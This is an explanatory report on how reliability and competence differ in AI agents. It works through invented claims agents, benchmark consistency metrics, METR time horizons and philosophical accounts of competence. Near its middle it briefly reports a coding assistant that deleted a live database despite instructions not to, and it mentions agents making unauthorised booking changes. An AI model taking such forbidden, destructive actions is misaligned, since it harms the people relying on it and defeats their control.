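# Competence and Reliability in AI Systems: What Coping with New Circumstances Adds to Steady Performance

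## Steady performance and the ability to cope with change

A system can do one job well, day after day, and still fail when the job changes. Engineers call the steady performance reliability. The ability to act well after circumstances change what should be done has no settled name, so this report calls it competence. The distinction has long applied to human workers: a clerk may never make a mistake on a routine form and still not know what to do when the law changes. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence because companies give whole procedures to agents, which are programs, usually built around a large language model, that take actions as well as answer questions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe agents that look up information, call software tools, plan sequences of actions and change digital or physical surroundings. *Agent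 Gym* (2026), a proposal for correcting agents through human feedback, lists document classification, data extraction and compliance checks among their typical tasks.

Developers and buyers compare agents mainly by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the main result is usually the average share of tasks that a system completes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this average is the same for an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks and one that fails at random at the same rate. Another weakness is that the average covers only the tasks in the set, and next year's tasks may be different.

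### Two claims agents

Suppose an insurer is choosing between two AI agents that process claims (the agents and their scores are invented). Familiar claims are the sort the insurer has handled for years under its present forms and rules. Changed claims are those where something about the form, the rules or the event is new. Agent A gets 99% of familiar claims right and 40% of changed ones. Agent B gets 96% of familiar claims right and 85% of changed ones.

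A claim counts as a failure if the agent finishes it but breaks a business rule in the process. *AgenTest* (2026), a method for finding such violations in agents, describes a booking agent that makes the change a customer asked for and leaves the records in a valid state, but breaks the rule that only the owner of a reservation may request a change.

Which agent is better depends on the mix of claims. If p is the share of incoming claims that have changed, the overall success rates are:

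- Agent A: 0.99(1 − p) + 0.40p = 0.99 − 0.59p
- Agent B: 0.96(1 − p) + 0.85p = 0.96 − 0.11p

These are equal when 0.48p = 0.03, so p = 0.0625. Agent B does better overall once more than 6.25% of claims, or one in sixteen, have changed. At the break-even point, both agents get about 95.3% right. If a fifth of the claims have changed, agent A gets 87.2% right and agent B gets 93.8%, so agent A makes 66 more mistakes per thousand claims.

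An insurer that tests both agents on last year's files will see agent A score 99 and the other 96, and will choose agent A. That is the wrong choice for any year with more than one changed claim in sixteen, and testing on ten times as many old files will only make the insurer more confident in that choice.

The 6.25% figure also favors agent A somewhat, because it assumes that every mistake is equally costly. Agent B makes 3 more mistakes than agent A per hundred familiar claims and 45 fewer per hundred changed claims. If a mistake on a changed claim costs five times as much, for example because an illegal payout leads to a fine, the break-even share drops to 3 / (3 + 5 × 45), or about 1.3%.

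### Three kinds of change

"Changed claim" covers too much, though. Consider three things that might happen to the insurer.

The first is trivial. Someone redesigns the claim form and renames the field "date of loss" to "incident date". Every claim still deserves the same payout, so an agent that starts making mistakes was relying on the label. Rabanser and colleagues test for this weakness by reordering data fields, changing date formats and renaming the parameters of software tools. Changing the wording of a request can cause similar failures. *AgenTest* notes that an agent may follow a rule in one conversation and violate it in another because the customer phrased things differently.

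Now suppose the legislature caps payouts for water damage. The claims look the same as before, but the correct payout is lower. An agent that carries on as before is now wrong, and the steadier it is, the more regularly it will be wrong. Real deployments face this problem. *PolicyBank* (2026) considers new regulations that arrive after deployment, when an agent has to comply before anyone has rebuilt the system around it. In one of its test cases, a shop allows exchanges only for a different version of the same product. A clarification then permits an identical replacement if the item is defective, and a customer comes in with a broken chair. *Agent Gym* counts changing business rules among three categories of failure in production, on the grounds that agents cannot absorb a new rule until someone modifies the code.

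Even if the agent were given the new rule, it could still misapply it. *RuleTrek* (2026) tests whether agents can find the applicable rules in a body of documents and then apply them. Eleven frontier models scored between about 27% and 55% on the two steps together, and the best model reached only 60% even when the researchers supplied a verified set of rules. Models therefore have this difficulty even when the rules stay the same.

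Finally, a delivery drone falls through a customer's greenhouse roof, and the insurer has no procedure for drones. The payout cap was also new to the agent, but the claims department could have looked it up, whereas nobody has written down how to handle this claim. The right action may well be to stop and pass it to a person. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University makes the same point about medicine, using the example of a program that looks for tumours in scans. The program should still read images correctly when they come from another hospital's scanner, which is a mild variation. If a scan shows a type of tumour absent from the training data, the program should ideally flag the image as one that it cannot judge well.

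Machine-learning researchers group all this under distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which developers trained or tested a system and the cases it meets later. Write x for the input and y for the right answer. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives compact definitions of two varieties:

- Covariate shift: the inputs change, but the relation of answer to input, p(y | x), stays the same. The redesigned form is an example.
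- Concept shift: p(y | x) changes while the inputs stay the same. The payout cap is an example. So is a newspaper's sorting of stories into local and world news, since the same article is local in one city and foreign in another.

The greenhouse case fits less neatly. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) also discusses the arrival of new categories under concept shift. The two are worth separating for an agent that has to act because the cap, unlike the drone, comes with a correct answer that the agent could find.

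The *stated conditions* of a system are the inputs, tools, rules and surroundings for which someone has specified or tested its performance. Engineers also call these the system's operating envelope. *Reliability* is steady success at a specified task under stated conditions, over repeated runs and over time. *Robustness* is keeping the same level of success when the features that change should not affect the right action, as with the redesigned form. *Competence* is the capacity to act well when new variables or different circumstances change what the right action is, as with the cap and the greenhouse. Because competence is a capacity, observers have to infer it from *performance*, which is what the system does on a given occasion. Linguists made this distinction between competence and performance familiar.

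Agent A is therefore more reliable on familiar claims. It is harder to tell whether agent B is much more competent, because its 85% score on changed claims mixes robustness with competence. Suppose that 60% of the changed claims differ only in the layout of the form, and that agent B gets 96% of those right, as it does with familiar claims. It must then get only 68.5% of the other changed claims right, a difference that a single score for all changed claims would hide.

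### Does a good familiar score predict the rest?

Real systems often keep their ranking when conditions change, unlike the invented agents. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested image classifiers on a range of shifts, including satellite pictures and wildlife photographs, and found that models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on shifted data too. For language models, *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares the rankings of 47 public models on 3,691 test items before and after paraphrasing. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect a swap, since one model that the researchers had deliberately trained on test questions fell 17 places on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when they changed the wording.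 But paraphrasing doesn't change the right answer, so the near-perfect correlation provides evidence about robustness and very little about payout caps.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report exceptions in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They trained many versions of a classifier on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, and found that higher accuracy on familiar data sometimes went with lower accuracy on shifted data. They found the same thing, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets. They explain that this can happen when a model relies on a pattern that later changes. For example, if a certain background usually accompanies a certain object in the training pictures, but the pairing is reversed in later ones, a model that relies more on the background does better at first and worse afterwards. They argue that earlier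 studies missed this because they sampled too narrow a range of models. Agent A could have reached its 99% similarly, by learning what a burst pipe usually pays.

How far accuracy falls also depends on what has changed. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), average accuracy on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, dropped by about 10% when only the distribution of the images shifted and by about 71% when only the relation between image and label shifted. When both shifted together, accuracy dropped by about 30% and the models ranked in nearly the same order as on familiar data. Under either shift alone, the ranking on familiar data predicted almost nothing about the new ranking. This odd pattern is a reason not to expect a simple law. The 71% drop also partly reflects the kind of classifier tested, which gets no notice that the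 relation has changed, whereas a claims agent might have access to the new statute.

Agent B's profile also has a real counterpart. Researchers at Stanford, whose results CSET summarises, evaluated more than 500 image models on five measures, including accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly varied data and the ability to recognise foreign data. Almost every adjustment to training improved one measure and barely changed the others. Pre-training, in which a model first learns from a large, loosely related body of data, did better, raising the combined score by over 10%. It slightly reduced performance on familiar data, so a test on that data alone would have made pre-training look like a step backwards.

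So reversals like the one between the two claims agents are documented but not typical. Most of this evidence concerns image classifiers from several years ago, and none of it comes from agents facing a new rule.

### The same words in other hands

Some writers use "reliability" and "competence" with their meanings exchanged. Anders Søgaard, writing in 2023 on whether machines can be trustworthy, counts someone as competent at a task if she will almost always manage it under standard conditions, meaning conditions representative of those observed so far. He uses reliability for how she performs when conditions change. He imagines a juggler from a culture where people juggle only indoors, in very bright rooms. For Søgaard, if she drops the balls as soon as conditions change slightly, that casts doubt on her reliability but not her competence. On the definitions above, she is perfectly reliable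 in bright rooms. She lacks robustness if she drops the balls in dimmer light, where the same throws should still work, and she lacks competence if she cannot adjust her throws to a wind.

In Søgaard's terms, agent A in the insurer example is more competent and agent B is more reliable, which is the reverse of how the words are used here.

Søgaard uses the pair of terms to argue against the philosopher Karen Jones. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Jones holds that a person is trustworthy if she is competent in the relevant domain and would treat the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. Machines presumably cannot do the latter, so on this account they cannot be trustworthy. Søgaard replies that Jones requires this responsiveness only because people can have a competence and decline to use it. Machines do not hold back in that way, he argues, so the requirement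 is unnecessary for them, and keeping it in the definition simply assumes that they cannot be trustworthy. He proposes "reliably competent" instead, which for a machine means high accuracy and robust performance across the user's cases.

The charge of circularity seems hasty, because Jones gives a different reason for the requirement. She argues that we already have the word "reliable" for rivers, dogs and people, and that a separate notion of trust is useful because it picks out something only reflective agents can do: respond to the fact that someone is depending on them. On that view, this responsiveness is what the concept of trust is for, and Søgaard has defined a related concept instead. The insurer need not settle this, because Søgaard's two conditions cover what it wants to know about agents A and B, whether or not they amount to trustworthiness.

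Medical educators use a third set of terms. Fraser and Greenhalgh (2001), in *Coping with complexity*, a BMJ article about training staff for the British health service, define competence as what individuals know or are able to do, and capability as the extent to which they can adapt to change, generate new knowledge and go on improving. *Examining the nexus between medical education and complexity*, a review of the field, calls the article a landmark and describes later authors who treat competency as a requirement for capability. Capability in Fraser and Greenhalgh's sense requires more than competence as this report uses the word, because it includes learning over a career. The term can also confuse readers who come from AI, where Pan and colleagues, for instance, use "capability" for what average benchmark accuracy measures. By that standard, a score of 99% on familiar claims is a sign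 of capability, whereas Fraser and Greenhalgh would look for capability in the 85% score.

Karlapalem (2023), in *A Case for Competent AI Systems*, makes a different distinction, between capability, which is what people expect a system to deliver, and competency, which is what it does successfully. His example is a 1966 Texas court case about a motel guest who walked into a closed glass door at night. Karlapalem says the guest had the capability to avoid the door, but his competency fell short that night. This distinction between what is expected and what is achieved applies in familiar and changed conditions alike. It is relevant to coping with change in one respect, because Karlapalem holds that a tool with 92% accuracy has a competency defined by the circumstances in which it works best, so the percentage alone would not describe it.

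Some engineers include coping with change in reliability. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) starts from the standard definition of reliability, which is performing required functions under stated conditions, and lists adapting among an agent's intended functions, so an agent that cannot adapt counts as unreliable. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) uses a separate term, "adaptability", for responding to novel circumstances, but also counts a failure to adapt against reliability. Rabanser and colleagues make robustness one of four parts of reliability.

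| Source | Steady success in familiar conditions | Coping with change |
|---|---|---|
| Søgaard | competence | reliability |
| Fraser and Greenhalgh | competence | capability |
| Karlapalem | competency, if the system achieves it | competency, if the system achieves it |
| Rabanser and colleagues | consistency, a part of reliability | robustness, also a part of reliability |
| *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness* | reliability | reliability |
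| *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework* | reliability | adaptability, which reliability depends on |
| Usage from here on | reliability | robustness if the right action stays the same, competence if it changes |

The usage in the last row keeps "reliability" close to its standard engineering sense, which ties it to stated conditions, and uses "competence" for the ability to cope with change. "Capability" would also have been a reasonable choice, but AI researchers already use it for benchmark scores, so it appears below only in reports of authors who use it. The choice affects only clarity. Readers who prefer Søgaard's terms can swap the labels throughout, and agent B will still overtake agent A once changed claims make up one in sixteen.

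## What reliability covers and how it is measured

CSET quotes an engineering definition of reliability from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under which a reliable item can perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. Performing without failure for a whole interval is a strict requirement, even for an accurate system. Agent A, the steadier of the two claims agents, gets 99% of familiar claims right. If its mistakes are independent, its chance of handling a hundred such claims without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. After 69 claims, it is slightly more likely than not to have made at least one. So whether the insurer should call agent A reliable depends on how many claims in a row it needs the agent to get right.

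### What a claim of reliability has to state

Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence.

Pan and colleagues want the definition of failure to cover how a system reached its result as well as the result. They count policy violations, unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe tool use as failures, along with correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning. But if the system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person, they count that as a success. These choices can change the measured success rate a good deal. Suppose an agent settles 95 of 100 claims correctly but skips a required identity check in 10 of those 95, and hands the other five claims to a person because it could not establish the facts. If only correct settlements count, its success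 rate is 95%. By Pan and colleagues' standard it is 90%, made up of 85 sound settlements and five sound referrals.

Pan and colleagues want the envelope to cover the intended users and the drift and attacks that developers expect, as well as inputs and tools. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component has broken, and an engineer who had tested the model only on current manuals would have found nothing wrong.

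Evidence of reliability comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it goes out of date. When someone changes the prompt, the model, a tool or a policy, Pan and colleagues want the affected parts retested, because the old results came from a different system. They would treat every lasting change a system makes to itself the same way, as a repair with its own version number. Each lasting adaptation therefore weakens the existing evidence of reliability, which is a problem for systems that people buy because they adapt. Failure counts also need a denominator, such as miles, hours of work or tool calls, because ten reported mistakes could be a very good record or a terrible one depending on how much the system was used.

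Once the rules for high-risk AI systems apply, Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require these systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but it sets no numerical target for either.

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet apply the classical definition of reliability to AI agents in general. Software engineers use that definition to calculate the probability of failure-free operation over a known distribution of demands. An agent on the open web meets pages, tools and instructions that its designers never listed, so there is no fixed distribution over which to calculate a failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose measuring the kinds of behaviour that aviation, nuclear and automotive engineers care about, and leaving the formal definition until later.

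The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the answer depends on the job. An insurer that uses an agent only for water damage claims can list the forms, tools and rules the agent works with, and can count its mistakes per thousand claims. A company that sells a general assistant can't do this in comparable detail and has to rely on indirect measures.

### Two agents with the same average

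An agent built on a language model can succeed at a task and then fail at the same task a minute later. Researchers use two measures of success over repeated runs. If p is the agent's chance of success on a particular task, then over k independent runs:

- pass@k is the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k is the chance of success in every run, p^k

A benchmark score is the average over all tasks of either pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. A programmer who can generate eight candidate programs, test them and keep one that works should look at pass@k. An insurer should look at pass^k, because a customer whose claim the agent wrongly refused gets no benefit from seven other runs in which it would have paid.

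Two agents can have the same average success rate of 80% but differ in which tasks they fail. A fixed agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while an erratic agent solves each task with probability 0.8 on each attempt.

| | Fixed agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@8 | 0.80 | over 0.99999 |
| pass^8 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

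These two agents are the extreme cases. Any agent with an average of 80% has a pass^8 between 0.17 and 0.80, and the average alone doesn't show where in that range it falls.

The fixed agent is usually easier to work with, because its owner can find the tasks it fails and send them elsewhere. The erratic agent's one advantage is that trying again usually works, if somebody notices the failure. A second copy of the same model may not help much in detecting it. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so an engineer cannot multiply their failure rates to get the chance that they all fail.

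Rabanser and colleagues use outcome consistency, the measure in the last row. For each task they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's chance of success, and then average over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Pass^2, the chance of succeeding twice in a row, equals the average success rate minus (1 − outcome consistency)/4. For the erratic agent, that is 0.80 − (1 − 0.36)/4 = 0.64, which matches 0.8².

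Outcome consistency can be as high for steady failure as for steady success, so consistency scores need an accuracy figure beside them. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports that this small model, released in 2024, solved 20.5% of a set of airline customer-service tasks with an outcome consistency of 0.76. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page reports 60.3% and 0.80 on the same tasks. The consistency scores are close, but by the formula above GPT-5.2 would succeed twice in a row on roughly 55% of tasks and Claude 3 Haiku on roughly 14%. Because this report defines reliability as steady *success*, GPT-5.2 is much more reliable on these tasks.

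The measure also scores agents too high when there are few runs. Over five runs, an agent that flips a coin on every task will score 0.2 on average, because on some tasks four or all five runs will have the same result by chance.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, their post announcing the preprint. Readers then noticed that the original formula overstated the variation between runs, so that any task without a unanimous result scored 0, even one with four successes in five runs. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard that accompanies the study, explains the correction, which raises the score for four successes in five to 0.36.

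### Twelve metrics for agents

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only part of what engineers mean by reliability. In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these with twelve metrics. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customers contacting an airline, and an agent succeeds if it leaves the booking database in the correct state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

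Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in the output, to zero where the model allowed it. Answers still varied, partly because of rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers. The researchers then repeated the tests using five paraphrases of each task, which another model wrote with realistic typos and abbreviations. They also tested the agents with altered data formats and with tool calls that failed with a probability of 0.2. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

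The ranges below come from Princeton's corrected results for the 15 agents. In every row, 1 is the best possible score.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same result on repeated runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Action types | Same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Action order | Same sequence of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
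| Consistency | Resources | Similar cost and time | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy kept when formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy kept when wording changes | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Higher confidence in successes than failures (chance = 0.5) | 0.54–0.75 |
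| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence close to the actual result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks without a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 |

The agents were better at choosing the same kinds of action on each run than at taking them in the same order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a problem. Whether that variation matters depends on the job. An auditor who has to reconstruct what an agent did would want it to work the same way every time, while someone using it to brainstorm would not. The researchers allow users to drop the metrics that don't suit their purpose.

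In the robustness results, most agents coped well with broken tools but badly with rephrased instructions, which Rabanser and colleagues call counterintuitive. Part of the explanation may lie in how they simulated the faults. According to the pseudocode in their appendix, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so a fault rate of 0.2 means that about 2% of calls fail for good. This is a mild test, and it is not surprising that many agents scored close to 1. The rephrasing test had no similar safeguard. Rephrasing did the most damage on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a question slightly may start an entirely different web search. An airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a small misreading does less harm.

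The robustness scores are ratios, so they also need to be read alongside accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy did not fall when the researchers reworded the airline tasks, so it scored 1.00. GPT-5.2 scored 0.87 because its accuracy fell from about 60% to about 53%, but most buyers would still prefer it.

The predictability metrics have moved in different directions. Recent models are much better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matches how often they are right. Discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks have gone wrong, has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help its owner decide which results to check.

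To measure safety, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check the records of each run for violations such as unauthorised booking changes or skipped identity checks. Newer models committed fewer violations, and the most common kind was wrong charges and refunds. The dashboard only weakly supports the researchers' description of the harm scores as generally high, meaning that most violations were mild or moderate. Ten of the 15 agents score 0.50 or less, so their average violation was of at least medium severity on the study's scale.

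The overall reliability score is the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. On the airline tasks, for example, GPT-5.2 scores 0.80 for consistency, 0.92 for robustness and 0.69 for predictability, and its overall score is 0.81.

### Has reliability really lagged behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose steadily over two years of new models while reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

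The reliability scale somewhat exaggerates the contrast with accuracy. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the least accurate agent is the one that scores 0.69, so a very poor agent is already more than two-thirds of the way up the reliability scale. Measured from that agent's scores, the best agents close 76% of the gap to perfect accuracy and 58% of the gap to perfect reliability, so accuracy is still ahead, but by less than it appears from the trend lines.

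Other weaknesses make the finding tentative, as the researchers acknowledge. They used two benchmarks, each with only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). There were only 26 airline tasks, so each accounts for almost 4% of the score. The researchers chose how to define and weight the metrics, although they settled the list before running the experiments. They set the temperature to zero, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. They measured confidence by asking the agents to rate their own, because ordinary customers cannot see the models' internal probabilities.

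Mistakes in the test itself also affected the scores. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy was higher and calibration markedly better on the cleaned set of airline tasks than on the full set, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. On GAIA, they found that agents could get the answers from a file in an accessible folder and from public websites, and that a missing software component had made agents fail every task involving a spreadsheet. They fixed these problems for the final version, but the early figures still circulate and should be read with care.

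Rabanser and colleagues also claim that their metrics would have given early warning of several real failures. For example, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The claim is plausible, but they did not test either product, and matching a known failure to a metric afterwards is much easier than predicting which low score will lead to a failure.

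### Would enough accuracy make reliability redundant?

Agents with the same imperfect accuracy can differ in the pattern of their failures and in how much a slight change of wording hurts their performance. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would make separate work on reliability unnecessary, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence every time. But they say this argument has little practical force, because current agents are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

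The mathematics of the fixed and erratic agents shows how quickly the objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. For an average success rate a, outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², and pass^8 is at least a^8.

| Average success | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Lowest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.92 |

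Two agents with 80% accuracy, which is about the accuracy of the best agents in the study, can still differ a lot in reliability, but at 99% they can hardly differ in consistency. The objection is therefore partly right about consistency well before accuracy is perfect. It is weaker for robustness, because 99% accuracy on a fixed set of tasks doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy on a rephrased set.

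Rabanser and colleagues think that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting needs between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before its owner can stop worrying about the pattern of its failures, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. An agent handling 100,000 insurance claims a year would make about 100 mistakes at the bottom of that range and one at the top. Rabanser and colleagues do not derive the range, which presumably depends on how serious a mistake would be.

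A buyer would also struggle to verify such figures. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials with no failures. For 99.999%, the tester needs about 300,000. In the Princeton study, each agent made 130 ordinary runs on the airline tasks and 825 on GAIA.

Rabanser and colleagues say they could also be wrong if the recent trend in reliability continues in a straight line, which would bring agents to a perfect score in about three years. They don't expect this because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That matches experience in other branches of engineering, but they present it as an expectation, and two years of data are not enough to show whether they are right.

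### What a stricter standard does to a score

Work by METR, a research organisation that measures how difficult a task AI systems can complete, also shows the effect of requiring more than average success. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%. Both horizons measure task difficulty in human working time, not how long the model takes.

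| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original task suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the horizon by a factor of nearly 11 for Claude Opus 4.5 and at least 5 for Claude Mythos Preview. People who hear that a model can do "five-hour tasks" may not realise that its horizon in the same measurements is under half an hour if it has to succeed 80% of the time.

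Even an 80% success rate would be a poor standard for a claims department. Extending the same curves to 99% gives a horizon of about 7 seconds for Claude Opus 4.5 and at most about 4 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. These are very rough estimates, because they depend on the assumed shape of the curve in a region where a few faulty tasks could change the result completely. But they suggest that the 50% horizon may be far longer than the horizon at a success rate high enough for a company to leave an agent unsupervised.

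In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower bound. The two rows in the table come from different versions of the task suite. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the revised suite, and a correction two months later reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but did not consider them robust.

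The 80% horizon is a stricter standard, but it still measures average success, so it cannot distinguish the fixed agent from the erratic one. A model could reach 80% on three-hour tasks by always solving the same 80% of them, or by having an 80% chance of solving each one. Telling these cases apart requires repeated runs of the same task.

### What better scores might leave unchanged

The Stanford results on image models that CSET summarises suggest that developers who train their models to do well on reliability metrics would improve the scores they aimed at and perhaps not much else. When the Stanford researchers added slightly edited copies of images to the training data, for instance, models coped better with small variations but showed no clear improvement in calibration or in recognising foreign images. CSET concludes that developers can improve one property without damaging the others.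 It also concludes that models may score better in the laboratory without doing any better in real use, since nobody measured success in real use there.

Language-model agents could behave differently from image classifiers, partly because developers pre-train every large language model, and pre-training was the main exception in the Stanford results. Still, the agents in the Princeton study show some of the same unevenness. Their calibration improved, but their discrimination on GAIA did not.

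None of these metrics measures competence in the sense used here, and the three robustness metrics measure only robustness. Rabanser and colleagues designed their changes of wording and format to preserve meaning, so the correct refund or answer stays the same. The injected faults come closest to an exception, because an agent that gets an error message should do something different next, such as try another source. However, the result that counts as success does not change. The researchers point out that their tests omit many of the changes that agents meet in use, including new versions of the software they connect to, and they recommend benchmarks that vary much more.

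A competent agent could score poorly on one of the consistency metrics, which measures whether an agent takes the same actions in the same order each time. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that always follows the same sequence is easier to audit but may be less adaptive than one that explores different routes. A developer who trained for a high score on this metric could end up with an agent that opens the same files in the same order and applies last year's rule to each of them.

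## What it is to have a competence

An agent that applies last year's rule to every claim can have a perfect record until the rule changes. It was never able to cope with such a change, but no one could have known that from its record. Philosophers call such a property a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way if certain circumstances arise. Sugar is soluble even when dry, because it would dissolve if it were put in water.

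Competence is also a disposition. It concerns what a system would do, so no finite record of successes can establish whether the system has it. Suppose two agents have each settled 10,000 water damage claims correctly. One works out every payout from the policy, and the other pays whatever similar claims received before. Their decisions agree as long as the policy stays the same, so another 10,000 claims of the same sort wouldn't distinguish them. A record of failures can also mislead, because a system may have an ability that the test conditions prevent it from showing, just as a vase packed in bubble wrap is still fragile.

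Most philosophers and psychologists use "competence" for any ability that underlies a performance, including the ability to do a routine job. The ability to cope when the right action changes is a special case, so their accounts apply to it, though some cover it in more detail than others.

### Four accounts

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguishes habits from intelligent capacities. When people act from habit, each performance is a copy of the one before. When they exercise an intelligent capacity, they are still learning, and earlier performances modify later ones. People acquire intelligent capacities by training and habits by drill, as when children learn the multiplication table by heart. Ryle gives the example of a mountaineer who uses an intelligent capacity to cross icy rocks in the dark in a high wind, making tests as he goes and staying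 ready for emergencies.

This is close to the contrast between the two claims agents, but it is too strict if taken literally. Developers usually fix a language model's weights, the numbers learned in training, before they release it, so handling a claim does not change the model. The software around the model can make up for this by storing logs and facts for later use, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. Learning on the job may not be necessary for competence anyway, since a doctor with severe amnesia might still diagnose an unusual case well. The mountaineer is competent on these rocks because he fits his steps to them, which is an ability he gained by learning.

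The epistemologist Ernest Sosa defines a competence as a disposition to succeed when one tries. A complete competence has three parts: skill, shape (the condition one is in) and situation. A good driver who is asleep still has her skill but is in no shape to drive, and when she is awake on an icy road, she is in the wrong situation. Sosa also requires success to come from the competence. If one gust of wind blows an archer's arrow off course and a second gust blows it back, the archer shot skilfully and hit the target, but the skill does not explain the hit. For an AI agent, skill would correspond roughly to what training has put into the model, shape to its settings and computing budget, and situation to the prompt, tools and data.

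Noam Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), calls a speaker's knowledge of a language competence and the actual use of the language performance. Memory limits and distractions affect performance but leave the knowledge intact. English speakers get lost in "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", although it only repeats a construction they handle easily in "The cat the dog chased died". The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction, since a machine may fail only because it had no fair chance to show what it can do. One study had found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When he put a few worked examples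 in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They define it this way to avoid the question of whether a machine knows anything. The definition leaves open which conditions are ideal, and in one sense a prompt that contains the answer would be ideal.

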